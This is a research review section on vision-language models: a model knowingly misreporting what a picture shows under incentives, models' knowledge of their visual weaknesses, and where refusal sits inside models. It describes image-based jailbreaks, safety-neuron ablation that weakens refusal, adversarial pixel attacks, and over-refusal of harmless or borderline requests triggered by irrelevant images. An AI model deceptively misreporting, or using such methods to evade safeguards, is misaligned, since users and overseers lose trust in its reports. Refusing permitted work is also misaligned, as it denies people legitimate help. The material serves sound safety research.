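To justify this description, a researcher first has to show that the model reliably answers correctly about the same picture when nothing pushes it toward a different answer. The X-ray study has no such check, and the near-chance scores on pathology questions are too low to serve as one.

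The particular fact must also be present in the run that produces the false report. A signal that something is unusual, like the one for black pictures, isn't enough. Evidence that the fact is present can come from a probe, if the text alone can't explain the probe's success, or from a reading that the model writes in the same answer.

Finally, the false report has to depend on the fact. Repeating a user's wrong answer is no evidence of this, because the user supplied the answer. But if a model's reports are three units away from the truth on 117 of 120 different pictures, that is strong evidence, because the model could hardly do this without using the true position. Activation patching could test the same dependence inside the model. Replacing the states for a circle at 12 with those for a circle at 7 should change a shaded report from 15 to 10.

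By these standards, Qwen2.5-VL 3B's reports under incentives are the strongest evidence so far that a model can read a picture correctly and report something else.

### Can models report their own visual weaknesses?

An honest model would still mislead its users if it didn't know which visual tasks it does badly. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth. Before each prediction, the model saw a description of the task and two examples.

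Most open models were overconfident. On average, they predicted 84% and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models were underconfident. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, predicted 18 points less than it achieved.

They were worse at predicting which tasks would be hard. When two kinds of task were compared, the open models' predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, close to chance. Using the other models' average accuracy to pick the harder task worked 94% of the time, because most models do badly on the same tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large pictures, where it scored 94%.

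Most models also overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy. Yet 22 of the 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three.

Kim and Moon then trained three models to predict their own accuracy. The models' predictions came to roughly match their overall accuracy, even on kinds of task left out of the training. But the models still identified the easier of two such tasks only 48% to 68% of the time.

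#### Information that appears while the model answers

A model's weaknesses are easier to assess once it starts answering. Kim and Moon gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers.

They tested whether this number reflects weaknesses particular to one model, beyond the difficulty all models share. They used the other models' accuracy to predict each model's accuracy on every task, and kept the differences between predicted and actual accuracy. They did the same for the model's answer probabilities and its stated predictions, then correlated each set of differences with the differences in accuracy. The average correlation was 0.26 for answer probabilities and 0.12 for the predictions that models stated beforehand, with an interval that included zero for the stated predictions.

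Asking the models how confident they were right after each answer helped little (correlation 0.13), and probes on the hidden states before the answer began also found little. The information appears in the probabilities as the models answer, but their statements about themselves mostly fail to reflect it. This pattern doesn't suggest concealment, since there is no sign that the models had the information when they made their predictions.

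Someone who relies on a model's reports about images can therefore learn more about its weak points from its answer probabilities than from its own description of them. With five questions per task, the probabilities are still only a modest guide. With all the questions of each kind, the average correlation rose to 0.36 for the open models, and it reached 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna.

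## Where refusal is located inside the model

To refuse a request because of a picture, a model has to represent what the picture shows, such as a bomb, recognize that helping would be harmful, and turn that judgement into a refusal. The judgement also depends on the request, since "Is this dangerous?" and "How do I make this product?" call for different answers about the same photograph. Language-side alignment teaches judging and refusing mostly with text. Many studies of how pictures interact with this training call all three steps "safety", so it takes some care to tell which step a result concerns.

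### Refusals mostly follow the words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 472 harmful requests, they varied the text and the picture separately. The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral sentence asking the model to list the steps of the activity in the picture. With the neutral sentence, only the picture can make the request harmful.

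The table gives refusal rates averaged over the ten models, calculated from their full results. In the last column, the picture shows the harmful request as written text.

| Text | No picture | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Picture of the written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 92.6% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Unrelated harmless question | 2.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
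| "List the steps" | – | – | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the text is harmful, the picture makes little difference to how often the models refuse. Refusal rates are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refuse as plain text.

When the question was harmless, models refused 18.0% of the time with a harmful picture and 13.9% of the time with an ordinary photograph, so the harmful content added only about four points. Such a small increase is reasonable, since a harmless question usually deserves an answer whatever the picture shows.

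Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the last row limits that conclusion. The neutral sentence was the same every time, yet models refused in 65.3% of cases when the picture was harmful, ranging from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Many models can evidently recognise harm in a picture and refuse because of it, if the request asks for help with what the picture shows.

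Pictures of written requests drew more refusals than other harmful pictures did, probably because the model reads the words and then treats them much like typed ones. Refusal doesn't fully transfer from text to images, though. GLM-4.1V refused 79.2% of the typed requests and 61.7% of the same requests as pictures. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also reports that three models gave more harmful answers when the whole instruction was moved into an image.

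### Neurons found with text and with pictures

To find where refusal happens, Li and colleagues searched the language backbone for safety neurons. A neuron here is a single number that the backbone computes inside a layer, and a safety neuron is one that helps cause refusals. The search had three steps:

- **Screening.** They compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons (out of about a million) whose values differed most.
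- **Testing.** They replaced a candidate's value with its average over harmless requests. A neuron passed if this made the model less likely to begin with a refusal word, by a larger amount than the same change to control neurons.
- **Repeating.** They disabled the neurons that had passed and searched twice more, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are gone.

With text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same datasets and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another dataset. Scores on a general knowledge exam changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

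The same search with harmful photographs and the neutral sentence found between zero and nine neurons. Disabling these also lowered refusal on pictures from the same collection, but had no systematic effect on other pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling a single neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on the original pictures but did not change it on new ones. That neuron probably responds to some peculiarity of the collection, 83% of which came from one dataset.

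The neurons found with text also take part in refusals that pictures cause, so pictures don't use an entirely separate refusal system. When Li and colleagues disabled these neurons, refusals of harmful pictures shown with the neutral sentence fell from 65% to 46% on average. The sentence was harmless, so the pictures must have caused those refusals. Disabling the neurons found with pictures changed the rate by between −7 and +24 points.

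The text neurons are therefore best understood as part of the decision to refuse, which text and pictures partly share. In some models they may affect only the wording. Disabling them in Gemma 4 31B lowered the rate of standard refusal phrases on one dataset by 23.5 points, but lowered the rate of refusals as judged by another model by only 2 points. Gemma mostly still declined, but in different words. The testing step makes it more likely that the selected neurons affect only wording, because it chooses them for their effect on the first word of the answer.

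### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues also ranked directions in the hidden states by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs, removed the top $k$ at one layer, and measured how much refusal fell. They report that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety requires at least 50.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model with a control for random directions, and its results don't support this contrast well. The table gives changes in the rate of refusal phrases, in percentage points.

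| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions | Pictures, net of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

For pictures, the effect grows from 33 points with 5 directions to 53 points with 50, but the effect of random directions also grows by 14 points over the same range. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the first direction alone has nearly as large an effect as all 50.

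For text, the effect levels off after 5 directions, but at only a few points. Most refusals survive, so those 5 directions can't contain most of what makes this model refuse text. Later layers may restore what the researchers removed at one layer. GLM-4.1V fits their description better, because removing 5 text directions lowered its refusals by 48 points and removing 50 lowered them by 52. In the three Qwen3-VL models, the effect for pictures grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but without a random control, it is unclear how much of that growth is specific to safety.

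The evidence that a few neurons contribute to refusing text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that visual safety is spread over many directions. The directions come from comparing harmful with safe inputs, so they could reflect the content, a judgement of harm or the refusal that follows. The experiment measures only their effect on refusal.

### Neurons shared by text, images and sound

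Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, found safety neurons common to several kinds of input. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6. For each kind of input, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on harmful requests and dropped those that also ranked highly on harmless requests. They then kept only the neurons that remained in all three sets.

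In Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5, disabling the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 16 to 22 percentage points on two benchmarks, while disabling equally many random neurons raised it by about one point. Tripling the shared neurons' activity lowered the rate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful answers to requests with images fell from 51.2% to 12.2%, and refusals of harmless text requests hardly changed. Tripling the activity also reduced harmful answers to videos, although the researchers had used no videos to find the neurons.

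The two studies selected neurons differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the scarcity of visual safety neurons in Li and colleagues' search. Li and colleagues required each neuron to affect refusal when changed alone. Yu and colleagues tested only the whole group, so their method can include neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect. They also started from neurons that respond to harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them, so some may register harm rather than produce refusals. Others may respond to particular topics, because the text, image and audio versions of the requests came from the same benchmark.

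Both studies are consistent with text and pictures triggering refusal through the same internal mechanism, which text activates more reliably. If they do share a mechanism, a harmful picture could fail to activate it either because the model doesn't represent the harmful content or because it represents that content in a form the mechanism doesn't respond to.

### Pictures that make a request look safer

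Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that adding a picture moves a model's hidden states toward those of harmless requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they compared each request and its picture with a text-only version in which a caption replaced the picture.

Probes on the last position of the prompt distinguished safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy in the text versions. New probes trained on the versions with pictures reached only about 65%. On inputs with pictures, the text probes classified about 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

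With "unsafe" as the positive answer, those last two figures give a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about +1.1. A probe that is 90% accurate, with equal error rates for safe and unsafe inputs, has a $d'$ of about 2.6 and a $c$ of 0. The picture shifts the states toward "safe" and makes the two groups harder to tell apart. If it only shifted them, a newly trained probe would have recovered the 90% accuracy.

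Zou and colleagues call this "safety perception distortion", but the measured loss is in the judgement of harm, or in the decision that follows from it, more than in recognising what is in the picture. The captions came from a multimodal model given the same picture, so the picture's content could be put into words, and the probes worked well on the captioned versions.

#### How much does the shift explain?

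The shift's cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. But the researchers had sorted the requests by outcome first. The answer begins at the last position of the prompt, so the hidden state there may already reflect a decision to help. In that case, the shift would reflect the decision rather than cause it.

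Their benchmark results also complicate the explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 49.2% of requests when they were text only, 45.4% when they came with a generated picture of the subject, and 69.3% when they came with an image of the key phrase written out. If pictures generally made harmful requests look safe, the generated pictures should have raised the rate too.

Zou and colleagues' remedy is more direct evidence that the shift matters. It removes the part of the shift that lies along $s$, the direction from unsafe to safe text:

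$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Here $x_{\text{image}}$ is the hidden state for the request with the picture, and $x_{\text{caption}}$ is the hidden state for the same request with the caption. This correction reduced the rate of harmful answers to pictures of written phrases from 69.3% to 39.7% and left ordinary visual skill almost unchanged.

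Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$, so the corrected state has the same position along the safety direction as the captioned version. The method therefore replaces the model's judgement of the picture with its judgement of a description. Its success shows that the position along $s$ influences refusal, but it does not show that the original state contained a correct judgement of the picture.

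### Pictures that lean toward refusal

D'Incà and colleagues' findings seem to suggest the opposite. They asked models to caption safe and unsafe pictures, then measured how far the hidden states at the last position pointed along the refusal direction found with text. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden states pointed strongly toward refusal for both kinds of picture. The direction also separated safe from unsafe pictures poorly in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B.

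The researchers suspected that all pictures share a component that lies along the refusal direction. To estimate it, they averaged the hidden states for plain, randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. After they subtracted this average from every state, unsafe pictures moved toward the refused texts and safe ones toward the answered texts.

Subtracting the same vector $\mu$ from every state can't add information about which pictures are unsafe. For an unsafe picture with state $h_u$ and a safe one with state $h_s$, the distance between them along the refusal direction $\hat{d}$ doesn't change:

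$$(h_u - \mu)\cdot\hat{d} \;-\; (h_s - \mu)\cdot\hat{d} \;=\; (h_u - h_s)\cdot\hat{d}$$

Removing a large shared component from the hidden states shifts their zero point but leaves the distance above unchanged. It can still raise D'Incà and colleagues' separation score, because that score also uses cosines, which divide by the length of each state. The distinction between safe and unsafe pictures was in the hidden states from the start.

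#### Using the direction to produce refusals

The zero point matters because the researchers' steering method pushes a state toward refusal only if the state is on the refusal side of zero. The table lists refusal rates for safe pictures first, then for unsafe ones.

| Model | No steering | Steering, original states | Steering, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
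| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused to caption nearly every picture. With it, the model refused to caption 68.1% of unsafe pictures and 7.3% of safe ones. Eight coloured images were enough to get nearly the same result.

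A direction learned entirely from text can therefore produce refusals for mostly the right pictures. The models must represent something about unsafe pictures that resembles what they represent about harmful text. That is good evidence that they perceive the relevant content and at least partly connect it with harm, even when they caption the picture without objecting. (Describing an unsafe picture isn't always wrong, so the low rates in the first column are not necessarily failures.)

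In a fifth model, Qwen3.5 9B, the method lowered the score on a general benchmark from 50.8% to 38.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model refusing harmless questions.

### One direction, two zero points

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why one found a shift toward "safe" and the other a lean toward refusal.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
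| Models measured | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B |
| Task | Requests about a related picture | Captioning a picture |
| Baseline | The same request with a caption | The zero point of the hidden states |
| Direction | Harmful against harmless texts | Refused against answered texts |

Different baselines alone could explain the disagreement. Suppose that, measured along the refusal direction, harmless texts average 2, harmful texts average 10 and harmful pictures average 6. Compared with harmful texts, harmful pictures are shifted 4 units toward the safe side, as Zou and colleagues report. Compared with zero, they lean toward refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues report. If plain coloured images average 5 and harmless pictures average 4, subtracting the plain-image average puts harmful pictures at +1 and harmless ones at −1.

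These numbers are invented, but they show that the two findings don't have to conflict. A lean toward refusal measured from zero is also a poor guide to what the model will do. Gemma's states for safe pictures leaned toward refusal, yet it refused only 0.1% of those pictures.

The two definitions of the direction are nearly the same in a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, because D'Incà and colleagues took their refused texts from a set of harmful requests and their answered texts from a set of harmless ones.

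D'Incà and colleagues found that the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33% of their harmful text requests. In a model like that, an average over all harmful texts consists mostly of requests the model would answer, so it may reflect harm more than refusal. An average over refused texts would reflect both. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) mixes harm and refusal in a similar way, comparing harmful texts that the model reliably refuses with benign inputs.

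To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure harmful and harmless texts, pictures, captioned versions of those pictures and plain coloured images in the same model at the same layer. If the pictures fall between the two groups of text, both accounts are right. To separate the model's judgement of harm from its decision to refuse, researchers would also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier work on text models that found harmfulness and refusal in distinct parts of the hidden states, so the distinction is probably measurable.

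### The same request with and without a picture

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They measured how hidden states change when a request comes with a harmless picture or one designed to defeat refusal. They tested five models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, at three layers each.

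Both kinds of picture shifted the states in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. This supports D'Incà and colleagues' idea of a component that depends more on whether a picture is present than on what it shows.

Yin and colleagues then subtracted the average shift for harmless pictures while the models processed the attack pictures. They used only requests that a model had refused without a picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack pictures had reduced refusal to 15.9%. Subtracting the shift at the middle layer raised refusal to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the shift worked reliably better than subtracting random vectors in 13 of the 15 combinations.

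In this experiment, adding a picture moves the models' internal states away from refusal, compared with the same request without a picture. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding and extends it to newer models.

The researchers also found that the shift resembles a refusal direction computed from text, with an average cosine of 0.35. Their description doesn't make clear whether this text direction points toward refusal or compliance. It most likely points toward compliance, because subtracting it made the models refuse more, by 17 points on average. The positive cosine would then mean that pictures push states toward compliance.

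#### Fewer refusal phrases or fewer refusals?

These refusal rates come from matching the start of each answer against a list of typical refusal phrases. When the researchers used a language model as the judge instead, it classified 81% to 95% of the answers to attack pictures as refusals, compared with 11% to 32% by phrase matching. Measured this way, the average gain from subtracting the shift was 8 points instead of 41.

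The judge also counted evasive answers as refusals, so its rates may be too high. Even so, much of what looked like a restored decision to refuse may have been a return to standard refusal phrases in answers that already avoided helping. Li and colleagues' result for Gemma 4 was ambiguous in the same way. D'Incà and colleagues also measured refusal by phrase matching, which can make a change in wording look like a change in safety.

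### The gap between image tokens and words

One proposed reason that a harmless image can affect refusal is that image tokens lie far from word embeddings in the backbone's input space. The backbone was trained on text to refuse harmful requests, and it may refuse less reliably when the input also contains vectors unlike any word.

The effect of a blank image fits this explanation. In *VLM-GUARD* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 15% of harmful text requests, and to 34% when a blank image accompanied them. In a plot of the hidden states, harmful and harmless requests were less separated with the blank image. The image contained nothing to misperceive and the harmful words were still in the prompt, so the blank image affected how the model assessed the text or whether it refused.

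This problem may be largely solved in newer models. The ten models Li and colleagues tested refused harmful text an average of 92.6% of the time without a picture and 92.5% with a blank one.

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) compared the modality gap with the rate of unsafe answers across several models. They measured the gap as the difference between the distributions of image and text states, summed over all layers. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.78 when the researchers measured the gap earlier, after the stage that connects vision and language.

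These correlations are weak evidence because they cover few models. The paper reports five but names only four. With five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also differ in their training data and design, which could affect both the gap and their safety.

#### Closing the gap in training

A training experiment provides better evidence. While training the projector, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between image tokens and word embeddings:

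$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

Here $v_a$ is one of the picture's $m$ image tokens, $t_b$ is one of the $n$ word embeddings in its caption, $L_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the caption, and $\alpha$ keeps the penalty from dominating. In an ordinary LLaVA model, the distances between image tokens and words were more than 30 times as large as the distances between words.

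The penalty lowered the rate of unsafe answers in LLaVA-1.5 by up to 16.3% without any safety examples, and performance on ordinary visual tasks stayed about the same. It also helped in two other models. The smaller gap persisted through later fine-tuning.

The intervention changed only how the projector was trained, so the gap, or something that changes with it, probably contributes to unsafe answers. The experiment can't show that distance alone is responsible, because the penalty also changes the length and arrangement of the image tokens. It also doesn't show that the models became better at recognising harmful content in pictures. The harmful request was in the text too, so a model could become safer just because the picture interfered less with its response to the words.

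## Harmful content in images: seen but not refused

A household robot gets the instruction to put the items on the counter into a glass jar. That is fine if the items are sweets, but not if they are detergent pods and the jar's label says it is for children. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, use this example to show how a scene can make an ordinary instruction dangerous. A model that plans the robot's actions can fail here in three ways:

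- **Misperception.** It takes the pods for sweets.
- **Misjudgement.** It represents the pods and the label correctly, but doesn't recognise the danger to a child.
- **Unused judgement.** It recognises the danger and plans the action anyway.

Attackers can target any of these steps. Small changes to a picture's pixels can corrupt the encoder's features. Splitting a request between picture and text can make its harm harder for the model to recognize, or make the model less likely to refuse when it does recognize the harm.

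Of the three failures, only misperception is a failure to see. To tell them apart, a researcher can ask the model what the picture shows, ask whether carrying out the instruction would be harmful, and then give it the instruction alone. But asking directly about harm may prompt a judgement that the model wouldn't otherwise make, so a correct answer shows that the model can recognise the danger but doesn't show that it did so while planning.

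### The same request, partly in a picture

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 972 harmful requests, each once as text and once as a picture with accompanying text. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Text only | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
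| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Across the four open models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points. The exact size of the drop is uncertain for LLaVA-1.5. The paper first reports that it refused 0.6% of all 972 requests, which is about six, but later reports that it refused 25.4% of 772 of the same requests, which is about 196. The two measurements must have differed in some way.

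The models might have refused less because they didn't understand the pictures. To check this, the researchers first asked GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two forms of each request had the same intent, and both said yes for at least 97% of the harmful pairs. Then they had GPT-5.4 mini classify the answers the open models gave instead of refusing. On average, 92% of these addressed the harmful request at least partly, and only 7% were off topic. (The percentages for LLaVA-NeXT, such as 68.75%, don't fit the roughly 930 requests it failed to refuse, so this check probably used a much smaller sample.)

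These checks make misperception an unlikely cause of most failures. But they can't show whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway, because a model can work out what a user wants without judging whether it is harmful.

#### Does refusal still work with a picture present?

Steering the models along a refusal direction found with text made them refuse 68% to 92% of harmless requests that included pictures. They refused at most 8% when steered equally far in the opposite direction, and at most 18% when steered equally far in a perpendicular direction.

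As in D'Incà and colleagues' experiments, a direction learned from text still triggered refusal when a picture was present. But the steered requests here were harmless, so a judgement of harm did not cause these refusals. The experiment shows that the last step, refusal, works if something activates it.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the harmful text requests lay beyond the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 42.6% of the versions with pictures. This agrees with the shift away from refusal that Zou and colleagues measured. The model may have represented the requests with pictures as less harmful, or it may have represented them as equally harmful without this moving them past the threshold.

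### Harmful videos with harmless questions

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models with 5,020 videos from safety benchmarks. It paired each video with a harmful question and a harmless-sounding one on the same topic, and also asked both questions without the video. The table gives averages over the six models, some of them calculated from the paper's full results.

| Question | Video | Harmful answers | Refusals |
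|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 14.2% | 77.0% |
| Harmless | None | 12.4% | 41.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 48.3% | 14.2% |

The models gave the most harmful answers when only the video was openly harmful. Yet when the researchers asked about the intent of 300 of the videos, 89.94% of the models' descriptions matched the reference at least partly. If that rate holds for the whole collection, unrecognised intent could account for at most 10 points of the 48.3% rate of harmful answers, so at least 79% of those answers would concern videos whose intent the models could describe. This is strong evidence against misperception as the main cause, though a model that can describe an intent when asked may not judge it harmful while answering a different question.

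#### A refusal signal that is hard to read

The researchers also measured how far the hidden states pointed along a refusal direction. The next table shows this signal for harmful videos paired with harmless questions, rescaled for each model so that the harmless question alone is 0% and the harmful question alone is 100%.

| Model | Refusal signal | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83% | 10.1% |
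| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 38% | 19.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 28% | 2.9% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 20% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −17% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −62% | 13.8% |

Zhang, Fu and colleagues conclude that harmful video activates refusal-related states, but usually too weakly to cause a refusal. Four of the six models fit the claim that these states are activated. The claim that the activation is too weak is harder to accept, because InternVL3.5 had by far the strongest signal and still refused only 10.1% of the time.

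The signal may not mean the same thing with and without a video. When the question was harmful, adding the video raised InternVL3.5's score from 3.7 to 30.2, while its refusals fell from 83% to 53%. None of the four conditions included a harmless video, so some of the rise could come from adding any video. D'Incà and colleagues found a comparable effect with pictures, a component that appeared in the states for all of them.

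The two Qwen models may be exceptions only because of their baseline. Without a video, they refused 91% and 57% of the harmless questions, perhaps because the questions asked about a video. Their refusal signal would therefore have started unusually high.

### Refusal lost in later training

The clearest evidence that models have judgement they don't use comes from comparing them before and after further training. *Streaming Tax* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2026) studied six models that developers had retrained to watch live video and decide when to speak. It compared each one with its original model, testing both in the same ordinary, non-live format.

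The researchers gave each model 200 harmful requests about videos and, separately, asked it whether fulfilling each request would be harmful. They also computed a harm score from the hidden states, scaled so that typical harmless prompts score −1 and typical harmful ones +1. The score columns show the retrained model's score minus the original's, on requests where only the retrained model gave harmful help.

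| Retrained model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Score difference after the request | Score difference before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDuet | 17.0% | 3.0% | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| MMDuet2 | 39.5% | 2.0% | −0.02 | −0.80 |
| AURA | 74.5% | 35.0% | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| LiveStar | 62.5% | 2.0% | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| ThinkStream | 39.5% | 4.0% | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| MOSS-VL-Realtime | 1.0% | 25.0% | −0.11 | +0.19 |

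For MMDuet, MMDuet2, AURA and LiveStar, 77% to 98% of the fall in refusals came from requests that the retrained model still called harmful when asked. In the first three, the harm score was almost unchanged when the model finished reading the request, and did not drop until just before the answer. Retraining seems to have left recognition largely intact but weakened its effect on the response.

#### The exceptions

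ThinkStream's hidden states show the same late drop, but its yes/no answers can't confirm that it recognised the harm, because on test prompts those answers separated harmful from harmless requests no better than chance (AUC 0.49). MOSS-VL-Realtime refused more after retraining, so there is no decline in refusals to explain.

LiveStar's harm score was already lower at the end of the request, which suggests that its recognition had weakened too. Weaker recognition explained none of LiveStar's 60.5-point decline when the researchers used one threshold for calling a request harmful, and 15.4 points when they used another.

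By contrast, when harmful requests came with still images from the HarmBench benchmark, most of AURA's decline in refusals came from requests it no longer called harmful. This is misjudgement, so a single model can fail in different ways on different material.

The late drop in the harm score also isn't limited to requests where a model newly gave harmful help. In MMDuet2, the drop was just as large on requests where neither version gave harmful help. Of the four models with a clear late drop, only AURA had a reliably larger drop on the requests it newly helped with.

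#### A video that wasn't there

In one test, Yang, Chen and Wang gave the models harmful requests as text only, with or without the added sentence "These are frames of a video." In five of the six pairs, the sentence made the retrained model's refusal rate fall by 12 to 26 points relative to the original's. Misperception can't explain this, because there was no video to misperceive. The retraining had apparently taught the models to comply more whenever the context suggested a video.

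LiveStar's answers to ordinary yes/no questions about images changed in a similar way. It answered "yes" 25% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Its criterion rose from +0.40 to +1.13, but its sensitivity didn't fall (1.96 before, 2.18 after).

### Judgements that follow superficial cues

Hinojosa and colleagues looked for misjudgement by changing a detail unrelated to danger. They took 67 household instructions, each paired with a safe and an unsafe scene, and drew coloured circles around the same regions of the pictures. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the refusal rates.

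| Circles | Instruction | Unsafe scenes refused | Safe scenes refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Check for risks | 34.3% | 14.9% | 0.6 | +0.7 |
| White | Focus on the circles | 41.8% | 14.9% | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Red | Focus on the red circles | 73.1% | 38.8% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Red | Focus on any circles | 46.3% | 17.9% | 0.8 | +0.5 |

Changing the circles from white to red made the model refuse 21 more of the 67 unsafe scenes, but also 16 more of the safe ones. Its ability to tell unsafe scenes from safe ones hardly changed, so the colour mostly made it more likely to refuse in general. Red circles had much less effect when the instruction didn't name their colour.

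The model often correctly refused unsafe scenes without identifying the actual hazard. With red circles, it refused 73.1% of unsafe scenes but named the hazard in only 28.4%. When the researchers tested this weakness with misleading markers, the model refused 83.6% of unsafe scenes and 80.6% of safe ones, and never identified the real hazard.

Misjudgement is the natural explanation, because a circle's colour doesn't change whether a microwave contains a knife. But in one example with a white circle, the model overlooked the knife altogether, so the marker may have changed which objects it attended to. In that case, part of the effect would be misperception. Refusal rates can't show whether this happened, but a probe for the knife with each colour of circle could.

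In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an irrelevant image raised refusal of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. The effect persisted when the models were told to ignore the image. One model also refused more often when the prompt only claimed that there was an attachment.

The fall in refusals in *MMALIGNER* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because there the picture carried part of a harmful request. A picture can also make clearly harmful text look more acceptable. Li and colleagues found that harmful pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal of harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture first, so it had not simply failed to notice the picture.

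### Misperception and more robust encoders

Models seem to misperceive ordinary harmful pictures fairly rarely, but deliberate changes too small for a person to notice can greatly alter the encoder's features. Better judgement of harm can't restore information that the image tokens have lost.

The usual defence is to train the encoder on altered pictures until its features are stable. Many such methods also keep the new features close to CLIP's original ones, so that the encoder still fits an existing model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained a LLaVA model around encoders that had already learned from altered pictures and captions on a very large scale.

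Under strong attacks, this improved accuracy on visual questions by an average of 11.7% over the methods tied to CLIP. It also improved captions by 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones people wrote. Training the joined model on altered pictures as well added another 4.3% in accuracy and 1.9 CIDEr points.

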